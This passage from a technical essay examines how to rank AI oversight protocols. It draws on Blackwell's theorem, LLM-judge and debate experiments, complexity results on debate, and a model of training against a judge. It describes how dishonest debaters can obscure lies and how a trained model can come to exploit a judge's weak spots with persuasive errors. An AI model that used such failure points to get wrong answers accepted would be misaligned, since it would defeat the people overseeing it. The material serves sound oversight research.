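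Under one protocol, the correct belief is 0% for a third of answers and 75% for the rest. The judge turns 75% into 62.5%, which is still high enough to accept, and averages 5 per answer. A more informative protocol splits the 75% cases equally into 62.5% and 87.5%. The judge turns these into 56% and 69%, wrongly rejects the first group, and averages only 4.58. But by its own beliefs, the judge expects 0.83 per answer from the first protocol and 1.46 from the second, so it would tell a developer who asked that the extra evidence had helped.

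An updating rule is Blackwell monotone if more informative evidence never lowers the average payoff in any decision, with payoffs calculated from the correct beliefs. It is strictly Blackwell monotone if every real improvement in the evidence also raises the average payoff in at least one decision. Whitmeyer mainly studies systematic distortions, in which the judge's belief depends only on what the correct belief would have been, and proves that Bayes' rule is the only strictly Blackwell-monotone rule among them. Grether's rule therefore fails the strict condition for every exponent except 1, as does a rule that moves only part of the way to the correct belief.

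If we drop the word "strictly", one other kind of rule passes when there are two states. A judge with extreme-belief aversion never holds a belief below, say, 10% or above 90%, but is correct in between. When the correct belief is above 90%, this judge chooses the action that is best at 90%, and that action's expected payoff is a straight line in the correct belief. The payoff curve therefore never bends downwards, so spreading out the beliefs can't lower its average. But this judge gains nothing from evidence that only separates 92% from 98%. With three or more states, the only continuous alternative to Bayes' rule that passes is to hold the same belief whatever the evidence.

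A second theorem evaluates decisions by the judge's own beliefs. By that standard, more information never seems harmful, and seems strictly helpful in at least one decision, exactly when the distortion is affine, meaning that it multiplies the correct belief by a fixed invertible matrix and adds a constant. Moving halfway to the correct belief is an affine distortion, so the underreacting judge valued the evidence even though it made the judge's decisions worse.

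The judge in the first example isn't a systematic distorter, because the judge's belief differs between one report and two copies of it, while the correct belief is 70% in both cases. Whitmeyer extends the result to other rules that meet two conditions: uninformative evidence must leave the prior unchanged, and signals with the same probabilities in every state must produce the same belief. Bayes' rule is again the only strictly monotone rule among them. Double counting violates the second condition, because one favourable report and two copies of it have the same probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, but produce different beliefs. Without that condition, other rules can also be strictly monotone, and Whitmeyer constructs one that caps beliefs less tightly when the evidence is more informative.

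### When the garbling order still matches an order by value

If a judge doesn't follow Bayes' rule, the garbling order might still match an order by value over some class of problems other than all decisions. Yang and Yang consider continuous updating rules that never merge two different beliefs and that leave the prior unchanged when there is no evidence. They show that a match is possible under such a rule only if the rule is divisible, meaning that the final belief is the same whether the evidence arrives all at once or in pieces.

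Under every divisible rule, the judge applies some reversible transformation to the prior, updates the result by Bayes' rule, and then reverses the transformation. One example is a judge who counts every piece of evidence twice. In log odds, this judge halves the prior, adds the evidence, and doubles the total, which returns the prior to its original weight and gives the evidence twice its proper weight.

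For this judge, some class of problems matches the garbling order. That class can't include every decision, because Whitmeyer's theorem guarantees that better evidence makes some decision worse. One example is the accept-or-reject decision above, where a single 70% report leads this judge to accept and lose 0.1 per answer. A value order that agrees with garbling has to exclude that decision, so the theorem doesn't help a developer who needs to make it.

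The judge who moves halfway to the correct belief uses an updating rule that isn't divisible. Suppose it reads two independent favourable reports, each 70% accurate. If it reads them together, its belief goes from 50% to 67.2%. If it updates after each one, its belief goes to 60% and then to 68.9%. Yang and Yang prove that for any rule that isn't divisible, there is some problem in which a person designing the evidence does strictly better by releasing it in stages. Extra turns mostly didn't help the persuaders in Li and Norman's model because the judge was Bayesian. An AI advocate facing a real judge might gain by choosing how to divide an argument between turns.

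### Fact-checks that led a judge astray

In a 2026 experiment, two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds, one defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Both could read a page-long description of the world, but the judge couldn't. The judge could ask another copy of the model, the "oracle", whether the description supported a particular claim, and the oracle answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Judges ruled on the same transcripts with different numbers of queries, so those with queries had strictly more evidence available.

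| Queries allowed | Error rate, 70B judge | Error rate, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

The last row comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others. If the true error rate with 20 queries were the same as with none, there would still be a 47% chance of seeing no errors in 39 debates. The result suggests that many queries are better than two, but it doesn't show that they are better than none.

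About 60% of the 70B judge's switches from a right verdict to a wrong one happened because the judge checked a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater and the oracle rejected it. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". A better oracle might remove much of this problem.

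The 8B judge had a different weakness. In about 80% of its switches to a wrong verdict, it had used the oracle to check a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant to the question, and then given that debater credit for it.

### A correct reference that undid the benefit of the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho tested what a judge should see when it checks news summaries for errors. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine 632 sentences that people had labelled as correct or wrong. The judge saw the summary alone, or with the original article, a correct summary written by a person (the reference), or both. The table counts each sentence that the judge didn't flag as accepted. Its acceptance rates are calculated from the published results.

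| Shown with the summary | Accepts a correct sentence | Accepts a wrong sentence | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.565 |
| Reference | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.552 |
| Article | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.618 |

The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when it saw only the article, and 70% when it also saw the reference. Two further runs gave similar results. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated the reference as a list of everything a good summary could say. Good summaries differ in what they include, so a correct sentence that the reference omitted looked unsupported, even though the article supported it.

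The verdicts with the reference look almost exactly like a garbling of the verdicts without it. Keeping a random 44% of the article-only judge's acceptances and turning the rest into rejections would result in accepting 30% of correct sentences and 7% of wrong ones. By these estimates, adding the reference made the verdict no better for any decision and worse for many, even though the documents the judge saw were together at least as informative as before.

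A reference can help on other tasks. For questions with one correct answer, balanced accuracy was 0.852 when the judge had the relevant background knowledge, and adding the correct answer raised it by about 0.05. The finding that a reference can hurt comes from one judge and one collection of summaries. It also relies on a language model to check whether the judge's complaints matched the labelled errors.

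Other material also made judgements worse. In a test on answers to questions, the judge raised 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with the source for a different question. An irrelevant document carries no information about the answer, so a Bayesian judge would have ignored it. In another test, removing the question raised the balanced accuracy of a judge without a source by 0.145, possibly because the question had led it to rely on its own mistaken idea of the answer. The two prompts also differed in wording, so removing the question may not explain the whole change.

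### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

People can also misuse additional evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) had 106 freelancers each answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

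Research improved the freelancers' beliefs on average, but when GPT-4 was wrong, they were more confident in its answer after the research than before. A Bayesian who understood the evidence would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but not on average, because informative evidence lowers the expected log-odds of a false claim.

A little bias can reverse this. Suppose each finding is 70% accurate, and a person misreads some of the findings that contradict the AI as supporting it. When the AI is wrong, 30% of findings support it and 70% contradict it. If the person misreads more than two in seven of the contradicting findings, most findings will seem to support the wrong answer, and the person's confidence in it will rise on average. The research may still be useful overall because the AI is right on most questions.

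Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 was wrong on only about a dozen of the questions, and online material may have been misleading for some of them. A large group researching the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would help separate the two explanations, but only ten people did this, and they were right 73% of the time.

Roughly half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be chance. In the first of two waves, the group with the list did significantly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers and changed the instructions. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to help, so the list may have wasted people's time. Someone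 who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75% of the time, slightly more often than either group overall.

In a separate study of 192 people, some participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning a model. This didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, though an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the model's initial answer was wrong. Participants who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities, with an average Brier score (a measure of squared error, where lower is better) of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who didn't. The arguments therefore seem to have helped participants catch the model's mistakes but made their forecasts worse. They may also have changed what participants asked the model, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they read the arguments.

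### Making the judge part of the experiment

A developer can avoid assuming a perfect judge by ranking verdict experiments instead of transcripts. Blackwell's theorem then applies to the developer, who must know the table and use it correctly.

The double-counting example shows why the developer must use the table instead of following the verdict. With one report, the judge rejects every answer, so the verdict carries no information. With two copies of it, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The second verdict experiment dominates the first, even though the judge's own decisions got worse. A developer who follows the verdict loses 0.1 per answer, but one who knows that an accepted answer has only a 70% chance of being right can reject it anyway. A developer who considers both mistakes equally bad can use the verdict to cut the error rate from 50% to 30%.

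Sometimes the developer has to follow the verdict, for instance because it feeds directly into an automatic release system. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study this situation. They evaluate evidence by its usage risk, which is the designer's expected loss when someone else's fixed rule chooses the action. It is the sum of two parts:

usage risk = lowest possible expected loss with this evidence + expected extra loss from the fixed rule.

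Better evidence can't increase the first part but can increase the second. In the double-counting example, the second copy leaves the first part unchanged and adds 0.1 to the second part.

Iqbal and Rainforth also prove when extra evidence is safe for a particular decision. For a rule that depends only on the correct belief, more informative evidence never increases the usage risk if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of that belief (equivalently, its expected payoff is convex). This condition is less demanding than Whitmeyer's because it covers only the decision the developer faces.

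The judge who always counts evidence twice, again starting from an even prior, accepts when its stated belief reaches 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The correct odds are then only √3 to 1, a belief of 63%. At that point the expected payoff drops suddenly from 0 to −0.46, so the curve isn't convex, and evidence that moves the correct belief just past 63% does harm. The developer can fix this for this decision by requiring a stated belief of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. That corresponds to correct odds of 3 to 1, so the judge accepts exactly when it should.

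The same fix doesn't work for a judge who double-counts only when reports repeat each other. A stated belief of 84% is correct if the two reports were independent, but it should be 70% if one was a copy of the other. A higher cut-off would prevent the bad acceptances but also some good ones. The developer would need to record whether the reports were independent, as well as the judge's belief.

### A ranking for one judge

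Including the judge makes the ranking much less general. A developer can no longer rank two protocols just because one transcript contains the other, and has to measure the verdicts instead. The ranking may also change with a different judge, a new version of the same model or a more experienced reviewer. In the programming debates described earlier, most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when a stronger judge read the same transcripts.

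Results for one evaluator transfer to another better in some cases than in others. Iqbal and Rainforth trained a system to choose which parts of a handwritten digit to measure before a fixed image classifier identified it. They used two classifiers that differed only in which part of the digits they had mostly seen clearly in training. A system trained for one classifier did worse when it chose measurements for the other. But in a simulated drug trial, designing for the wrong one of two similar statistical tests cost only about 0.2 million euros out of an expected 58 million.

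Ignoring the judge can increase losses much more. In another simulation, a manufacturer inspected goods before a sceptical customer decided whether to buy them. When the manufacturer stopped inspecting once its own decision was settled, the customer remained unconvinced and accepted fewer than 1% of the lots. The average loss was 0.648, compared with 0.524 for random inspections. A policy that took the customer's rule into account reduced the loss to 0.265.

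Iqbal and Rainforth show that more information can be safe on average across several judges even when it could hurt with each one. For example, suppose a developer assigns each answer to a random judge from a large pool, and the judges' cut-offs for acceptance are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If they all read the evidence correctly and reach belief b, a share b of them accept, so the average payoff in the earlier decision is b(4b − 3). This curve is convex, so better evidence always helps the pool on average. But the pool can still do worse than rejecting every answer, which would give 0. With no evidence beyond an even prior, it averages −0.5 per answer.

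### Better judges or less evidence?

Training judges to update correctly would make the original ranking of transcripts more useful. Whitmeyer's result suggests that a partial correction may not be enough to ensure that more evidence never makes their judgements worse. Judges who underreact instead of overreacting would at least do no worse with some evidence than with none. Training should therefore include repeated reports, irrelevant facts and wrong answers from a usually reliable AI, because a judge can do well on independent reports and still fail on these.

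The available experiments give little reason to expect an easy fix. Recchia and colleagues told participants in the smaller-stakes study that they could earn a bonus for good questioning strategies, but found no effect. They also trained GPT-4o on 72 records of online research by the two best performers, but it answered questions no better than when they asked it directly. Supplying a good argument isn't enough either, since other judges had failed to check correct critiques against the code in front of them. A simple instruction did help in the Hosho experiments, where requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered the share of errors found by only half a percentage point.

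Alternatively, the developer can show the judge less. A garbling of the transcript can produce a better verdict when the judge handles the full version badly. The developer could merge repeated reports for the double-counting judge, or leave out the reference for the news summaries. But removing material can also remove useful evidence. Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found almost as many errors as with the whole source (90.8% against 92.7%), but false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

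A developer might reduce confirmation bias by asking people to research a question and record their own answer before they see the AI's. The ten people who worked without GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. The errors probably aren't independent, since some questions are hard for everyone, and ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. But recording both answers would let the developer measure how often the person and the AI are right when they agree.

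Someone also has to decide what the judge sees. An AI with a stake in the verdict could select evidence that favours its side, as a debater does. A fixed rule, such as removing exact duplicates, is easier to check. The developer can still keep the full transcript in case a more capable judge can use it later.

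## What changes when the evaluator is limited by computation?

A judge may update perfectly on everything it works out but have too little time to work out much. With unlimited computing time, a judge could answer a mathematical question from its text alone and ignore any debate about it. A real judge may need the debate to know the answer rather than guess, and Blackwell's order does not capture this benefit at all. The theorems below are published results, and the calculations are new unless a source is named.

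If a large number ends in 1 and is the product of two primes, the primes' last digits must be 1 and 1, 9 and 9, or 3 and 7. An AI claims that one of such a number's prime factors ends in 3. This is true of about half of these numbers, including 8,051 (83 × 97) but not 7,031 (79 × 89). Finding the factors of a 600-digit number may be infeasible. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that factoring has no known polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number's length. This example assumes that settling the AI's claim without the factors is as hard as finding them.

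One protocol shows the judge a number, and another shows its two factors. A judge with unlimited time is always right under either protocol. A judge with an hour is always right with the factors but only half the time with the number. Blackwell's order still ranks the two protocols as equal. The factors are a function of the number, and multiplying them gives the number back, so each is a garbling of the other.

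The same is true of most debates about mathematics. If the debaters know nothing relevant beyond the question, someone with enough time could simulate them, so their transcript is a garbling of the question. Debates about an article that the judge can't see are different, because the speeches contain facts that no amount of computing would recover. This may be partly why debate helped more reliably in those experiments.

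### The step that fails

In the proof that a garbling can never be better than the original signal, the user of the original signal copies the other user's decision rule. Here, a judge who sees the number would have to apply the garbling by finding the factors, then apply the rule by reading their last digits. The algebra is still correct, and the combined rule still exists as a table with one row for every number, but the judge can't carry it out. In the other direction, the garbling is a multiplication, which takes a fraction of a second, so a judge with the factors can do anything that a judge with the number can.

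A natural repair is to count only the garblings that the judge can perform. If a judge can turn P's signal into Q's and still have time to apply any rule it would have used with Q, then P is at least as good as Q for that judge. The rankings by inclusion still hold, since leaving out a critique takes no computation.

But a judge with ten minutes who needs six to reconstruct Q's signal and six to act on it can't do both. Theorists avoid this problem by counting any polynomial-time procedure as feasible, because two of them in a row still take polynomial time, but that doesn't help a person with a deadline.

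### When some decision rules are off limits

van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, asks when Blackwell's inequality survives a restriction on the user's decision rules. Suppose g is a garbling that turns P into Q. The condition is that if the user of Q may use a rule d, the user of P may use "apply g, then d". P's user then has at least as many options as Q's, so the lowest expected loss under the restriction is no higher with P.

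Any restriction on a rule's results meets this condition. The results are the probabilities of each action in each state, and they are the same whether the user applies d to Q's signal or applies g and then d to P's. Fairness requirements are the main example. Suppose a developer must accept right answers at the same rate in English and Spanish, and must also accept wrong answers at the same rate in both languages. Half of the answers are in each language, and half of the answers in each language are right. The developer can use one of two judges, whose verdicts don't record the language. The even judge is correct 90% of the time in both languages, while the uneven judge is correct 100% of the time in English and 80% in Spanish.

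Without the fairness requirement, following either judge gives an error rate of 10%. With it, the even judge's error rate is still 10%, but the uneven judge's verdicts become useless, because any rule based on them treats the two languages differently. The developer has to ignore them and is wrong half the time. Van Rooyen uses an example with this structure to show that two experiments are incomparable. Neither judge dominates the other, because the uneven judge does worse under the requirement and no garbling of the even judge's verdicts depends on the language.

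There is a matching version of deficiency, the error that remains when one experiment imitates another. Let H(P) be the set of ways to process P's signal so that the output meets the requirement. The constrained deficiency is

δ_H(P, Q) = max over h′ in H(Q) of min over h in H(P) of δ(h∘P, h′∘Q),

where h∘P is P after the processing h, and δ is the ordinary deficiency averaged over a fixed prior. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the constrained deficiency is at most ε exactly when P's lowest permitted expected loss never exceeds Q's by more than ε. The theorem needs a requirement that survives any further processing and permits random mixtures of permitted rules. Fairness requirements like this one qualify. A requirement that estimates be right on average doesn't, because further processing can break it.

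| Imitation | Ordinary deficiency | Constrained deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven judge imitates even judge | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Even judge imitates uneven judge | 0.10 | 0 |

The fairness requirement makes the uneven judge a much worse substitute for the even one. It also lets us rank the two, because the even judge is now at least as good as the uneven one for every permitted decision.

A time limit is harder to fit into this theory because it restricts how the judge reaches a result. "Read the last digits of the factors" and "factor the number, then read the last digits" have the same results in every state, but only the first is quick. van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work. If the comparison allowed only polynomial-time garblings, the general theorem would cover a judge restricted to polynomial time, but it would give only the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. The other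 half would require a proof that whenever P is at least as good as Q for every decision such a judge can make, a polynomial-time garbling of P into Q exists.

### Usable information

Another approach gives up on garbling and measures how much a signal helps a limited user. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, choose a family V of predictors, such as all programs that finish within a minute. The usable information that a signal X provides about a state Y is

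I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log f(y | x) that any predictor f in V achieves, where f(y | x) is the probability f assigns to the true state. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors without access to X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

In the factoring example, the number and its factors each have 1 bit of mutual information with the truth of the AI's claim. If V contains only polynomial-time predictors, the number provides almost no usable information, but the factors still provide 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the similar example of an encrypted message, which becomes more useful once someone decrypts it. Computation can increase usable information even though it can never increase mutual information.

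However, the ranking depends on the family. Suppose two checkers independently report "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and an answer is right exactly when the reports agree. A linear model gets no information from the two reports, while a model that can compare them gets 1 bit. A single verdict that is right 70% of the time gives either model 0.12 bits, so the verdict is better for the linear model and the two reports are better for the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a signal can have high mutual information with the state and still provide little usable information to linear predictors.

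Like mutual information, usable information depends on only one loss and one prior, so it can't establish dominance. The earlier example of a verifier that sometimes abstains and a 90% accurate judge is a counterexample here too, because both signals are so easy to interpret that a time limit changes nothing. One could instead require P to be at least as good as Q for every prior and loss when users choose rules from V. That would restore the guarantee for every decision, but only for users limited to V, and there might be no feasible garbling to prove it.

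Usable information also describes the best predictor in the family, which may be much better than the actual judge. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that predictors be able to ignore the signal. The judge of news summaries still did worse after seeing a correct reference, because it didn't ignore the reference when it could have.

One advantage of usable information is that researchers can estimate it from examples, with a guaranteed bound on the error if the family of predictors is simple enough. The bound can be loose. For example, if predictors always give each state a probability between 1% and 99%, and researchers have 10,000 labelled answers, the published bound at 90% confidence allows an error of 0.33 bits out of the at most 1 bit there is to find in a yes-or-no question, before adding a term for the complexity of the family.

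*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) bases a broader measure on the program that describes a set of data most briefly within a time limit, counting both the program's length and the bits needed to encode the data with its predictions. The program's length is the "epiplexity", the structure that a time-limited observer can learn. The remaining bits are the "time-bounded entropy", which looks random to that observer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the paper proves that a deterministic program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. It also proves that the total can depend on the order of the data. For example, two primes followed by their product are easier to predict than the product followed by the primes.

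They found a similar effect with chess. Data that listed a game's final position before its moves was harder for language models to predict than data that listed the moves first, but the models also learned more structure from it. The difference disappeared when the models had little computing power. Epiplexity can't rank oversight protocols by itself, though, because it doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. A long transcript about an unrelated subject could score highly and reveal nothing about whether an answer is right.

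### What can a limited judge decide with help?

Complexity theorists compare protocols by the questions that a limited judge can settle with them. A protocol settles a question if an honest advocate can get a right answer accepted with at least some high probability, whatever a dishonest critic does, and an honest critic can ensure that a wrong answer is accepted with at most some low probability, whatever a dishonest advocate does. These two probabilities bound the rows of a verdict experiment. The bounds hold for every question that the theorem covers, so they don't depend on the mix of tasks, unlike a measured table, which averages over many questions.

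By this standard, the original debate proposal was very powerful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that computationally unlimited debaters can help a polynomial-time judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. But a single unlimited AI can do the same by answering the judge's questions, because IP = PSPACE. Debate therefore has no advantage over this kind of consultancy when the two are compared by the classes of problems they can settle.

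The tie depends on having a mathematically precise problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE fails when a problem depends on human judgements that the protocol can request, but with no description of how people reach them. It uses competition between debaters to get around this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-AI protocols for computations that consult such judgements. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, these protocols can work without an opponent if the conclusion survives errors in a small share of the judgements, or if the judgements have a special algebraic structure.

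### Debaters with limited time

The original result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited time. When their time is limited, a lie may go unexposed. Suppose debater A claims that the product of two 300-digit primes is itself prime. A divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Debater B must pick the range where this is false, A divides that range into ten, and so on until the judge can check a single number. With unlimited time, B would pick the right range every time and expose the lie. With limited time, B can still run the Miller–Rabin test, a quick test for primes, and be confident that A is lying, but can't tell which range contains the factor and would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

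Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The 2023 protocol avoids it by making A write out every step of the argument. B then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If human judgements are consistent, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The honest side's working time is roughly proportional to the length of the argument, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with that length. However, the protocol requires a full argument that people could check given enough time, and a list of every possible factor would be far too long.

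Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) extend the result to people who give varying answers. In their example, A reviews studies of caffeine and learning and must say how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in a given study. If A says 75% and B objects, the judge polls people, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The conclusion must not be too sensitive to these probabilities. If changing each one by at most x changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kx, the number of human judgements needed grows with K², regardless of the argument's length.

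The number of answers the judge collects can be very large even though it doesn't grow. Under the published formula with K = 1, the judge collects about 20 million answers to settle one objection. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a more careful analysis might reduce the figure.

This version accepts right answers with probability at least 0.6 and wrong ones with probability at most 0.4. Taking the majority of 101 runs reduces the error rate to about 2%. Repetition works here because the bounds hold for each question separately, unlike with the earlier judge, who always accepted certain wrong answers. But the theory defines the right answer by people's judgements, so a mistake that most people make counts as right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open what happens when human judgements are wrong on some questions.

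### Arguments that don't depend on one weak point

Prover-estimator debate is meant to avoid writing everything out. A divides a claim into parts, and B gives a probability that each part is true. A then picks a part and says whether B's figure is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until a human judges the last one. In the factoring example, B can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. A doesn't know where the factor is, so A will usually pick a range where B's figure is wrong by only 10 percentage points, and earns little for finding such a small error.

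The protocol reliably accepts right answers only if A knows the answers to all the parts and has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρx whenever each part is wrong with probability at most x. If ten parts must all be true, ρ is 10. If a conclusion needs support from a majority of published studies and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4. When A has only unstable arguments for a right answer, the protocol rejects the answer because B can't tell those arguments from obfuscated ones. The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

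The guarantee applies on average over a set of questions, and B's best strategy depends on A's. For ρ = 4 and a depth of three, the theorem guarantees that A answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if A's argument is stable for all but one question in 25,600 and A knows all the parts equally often. The bound on B's computing also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is about a billion for ten parts, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) assume that q is a small constant.

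*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. A again divides the claim and says which parts are true. B first checks whether the argument is too sensitive to errors, and A loses if it is. Otherwise B picks a part at random, and they repeat the process on that part until a person judges the last one. B gives each part i a weight tᵢ so that any set of parts whose reversal would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. B uses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ, and picks part i with probability tᵢ/ρ.

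If A's conclusion is false, the parts that A got wrong form one of those sets, so B picks a wrong part with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each further level, so with d levels B catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. This bound holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Suppose a claim needs a majority of its 99 sub-claims to be true, and A says that 66 are. Each sub-claim depends on 99 more in the same way, for three levels. If A's conclusion at any level is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 sub-claims it called true must be false, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Over the three levels, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/59, and about 270 runs reduce the chance that the lie goes undetected to 1%.

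| Method | Human judgements | Work for the debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | 970,299 | None |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | Work through all 970,299 claims at the bottom |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit | About 270 | A answers about 80,000 sub-claims |

The second row assumes consistent human judgements. Which protocol is better depends on whether human time or computing is scarcer. The third row also requires A to know whether a sub-claim is true without working through everything beneath it. No protocol can do much better than this while treating human judgement as a black box. For this example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* implies that B and the judge together need at least 58 judgements to reach an error rate of 1%, including those B makes by predicting what people would say.

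The sensitivity limit rules out A's list of ranges, because one false range reverses the conclusion. An honest debater can still show that a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test checks a number against another number, called a base. A prime passes with every base, while an odd composite number above 9 fails with at least three quarters of them. A can claim that the number passes with every base, under the rule that it counts as prime if it passes with most of them. For this argument ρ is about 2, and B exposes a lie at least three quarters of the time by picking one base at random.

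### How much does the judge have to read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define "debate query complexity" as the minimum number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict. Suppose a circuit of a million simple logic gates can compute the answer. Debater A writes down the output of every gate, and debater B gives the address of one gate that A got wrong. The judge reads the 20-bit address, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits. For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge would read 33 bits.

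They prove that debate can efficiently settle exactly the problems for which the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. They put the figure at around 20 bits for a million-bit input, whatever the problem's complexity. This is too low as a general rule, because the theorem allows the logarithm to be multiplied by a constant. If checking the debate takes a circuit whose size is the square of the input's length, their method needs about 43 bits, which is still very few.

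The result assumes debaters with unlimited computation and a judge who makes no errors. Each bit matters because the judge reads so few. A judge who misreads 1% of bits has a 21% chance of misreading at least one of 23, and misreading a bit of the address sends the judge to the wrong gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) list as an open question whether debates between real language models require the judge to read so little.

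*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human checking errors. The person rejects a claim as soon as it fails a check and accepts it once it has passed enough checks. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. Suppose each check would pass a false claim at most half the time if the person made no mistakes, and the person makes a mistake on 2% of checks. With five checks, a false claim gets through at most 3.8% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. With ten, these bounds are 0.14% and 82%. By the ROC test, neither pair of guaranteed rates dominates the other.

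## Does a ranking survive training against the protocol?

Every table so far describes how a judge treats the outputs of a model that isn't learning from that judge. Once a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, the model produces more of whatever the judge accepts, which changes the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Elasky and colleagues, whose debates supplied many of the earlier figures, did not study the effects of training. As before, calculations without a named source are new.

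### How training changes the table

Protocol A's judge accepts 30% of wrong answers overall, but the rate can depend on the type of error. Suppose seven in eight wrong answers contain plain errors, and the judge accepts 20% of these answers. The remaining one in eight contain persuasive errors, and the judge accepts all of them. The overall rate is then 7/8 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.30. Before training, 60% of the model's answers are right, 35% contain plain errors and 5% contain persuasive ones.

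A simple way to train the model is to teach it to reproduce the mix of answers the judge accepts. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After one round, 82% of answers (0.54/0.66) are right. But persuasive errors now make up five twelfths of the wrong answers, up from one eighth, so the judge accepts 53% of wrong answers. After two rounds it accepts 82.5% of them, although the judge hasn't changed.

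This reverses the comparison with protocol C. Suppose C's judge accepts 5% of each kind of error, so its table stays the same on the new outputs. At an even prior, A starts out more accurate than C (80% against 77.5%). It falls behind in the first round, when it begins accepting more than 35% of wrong answers. By the second round, C dominates A. Someone could release everything C's judge accepts, plus a random 75% of what it rejects. This would release 90% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, which is now better than following A.

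The initial tables also don't predict which protocol trains the better model. The next table shows the percentage of right answers after training against each protocol. In the columns marked "even", the judge accepts every kind of error equally often. In the last column, C's judge always accepts one wrong answer in 20 and always rejects the rest, so it still accepts 5% of wrong answers on average.

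| Rounds of training | A | B, even | C, even | C, with a weak spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 82 | 72 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 89 | 89 | over 99.9 | 87 |
| 10 | 81 | 99.8 | over 99.9 | 15 |

A dominates B when the only states are "right" and "wrong", yet after ten rounds of training the model trained against B is much better than the one trained against A. The two versions of C have identical two-state tables but opposite results. A developer who watched only the rewards would not notice the problem with A, because A's judge goes from accepting 66% of answers to accepting 92% over the ten rounds.

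In this model, wrong answers eventually take over if the judge accepts any one kind of wrong answer more often than it accepts right answers. A stricter judge isn't necessarily safer. C's judge accepts only 60% of right answers, so an error it accepted 70% of the time would eventually take over. The same error would die out under A, whose judge accepts 90% of right answers. Rad and colleagues assumed a single acceptance rate for all wrong outputs, so they found that the outcome depends only on the sign of J, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. They add that these rates may drift during training, in which case J gives only the current direction of learning.

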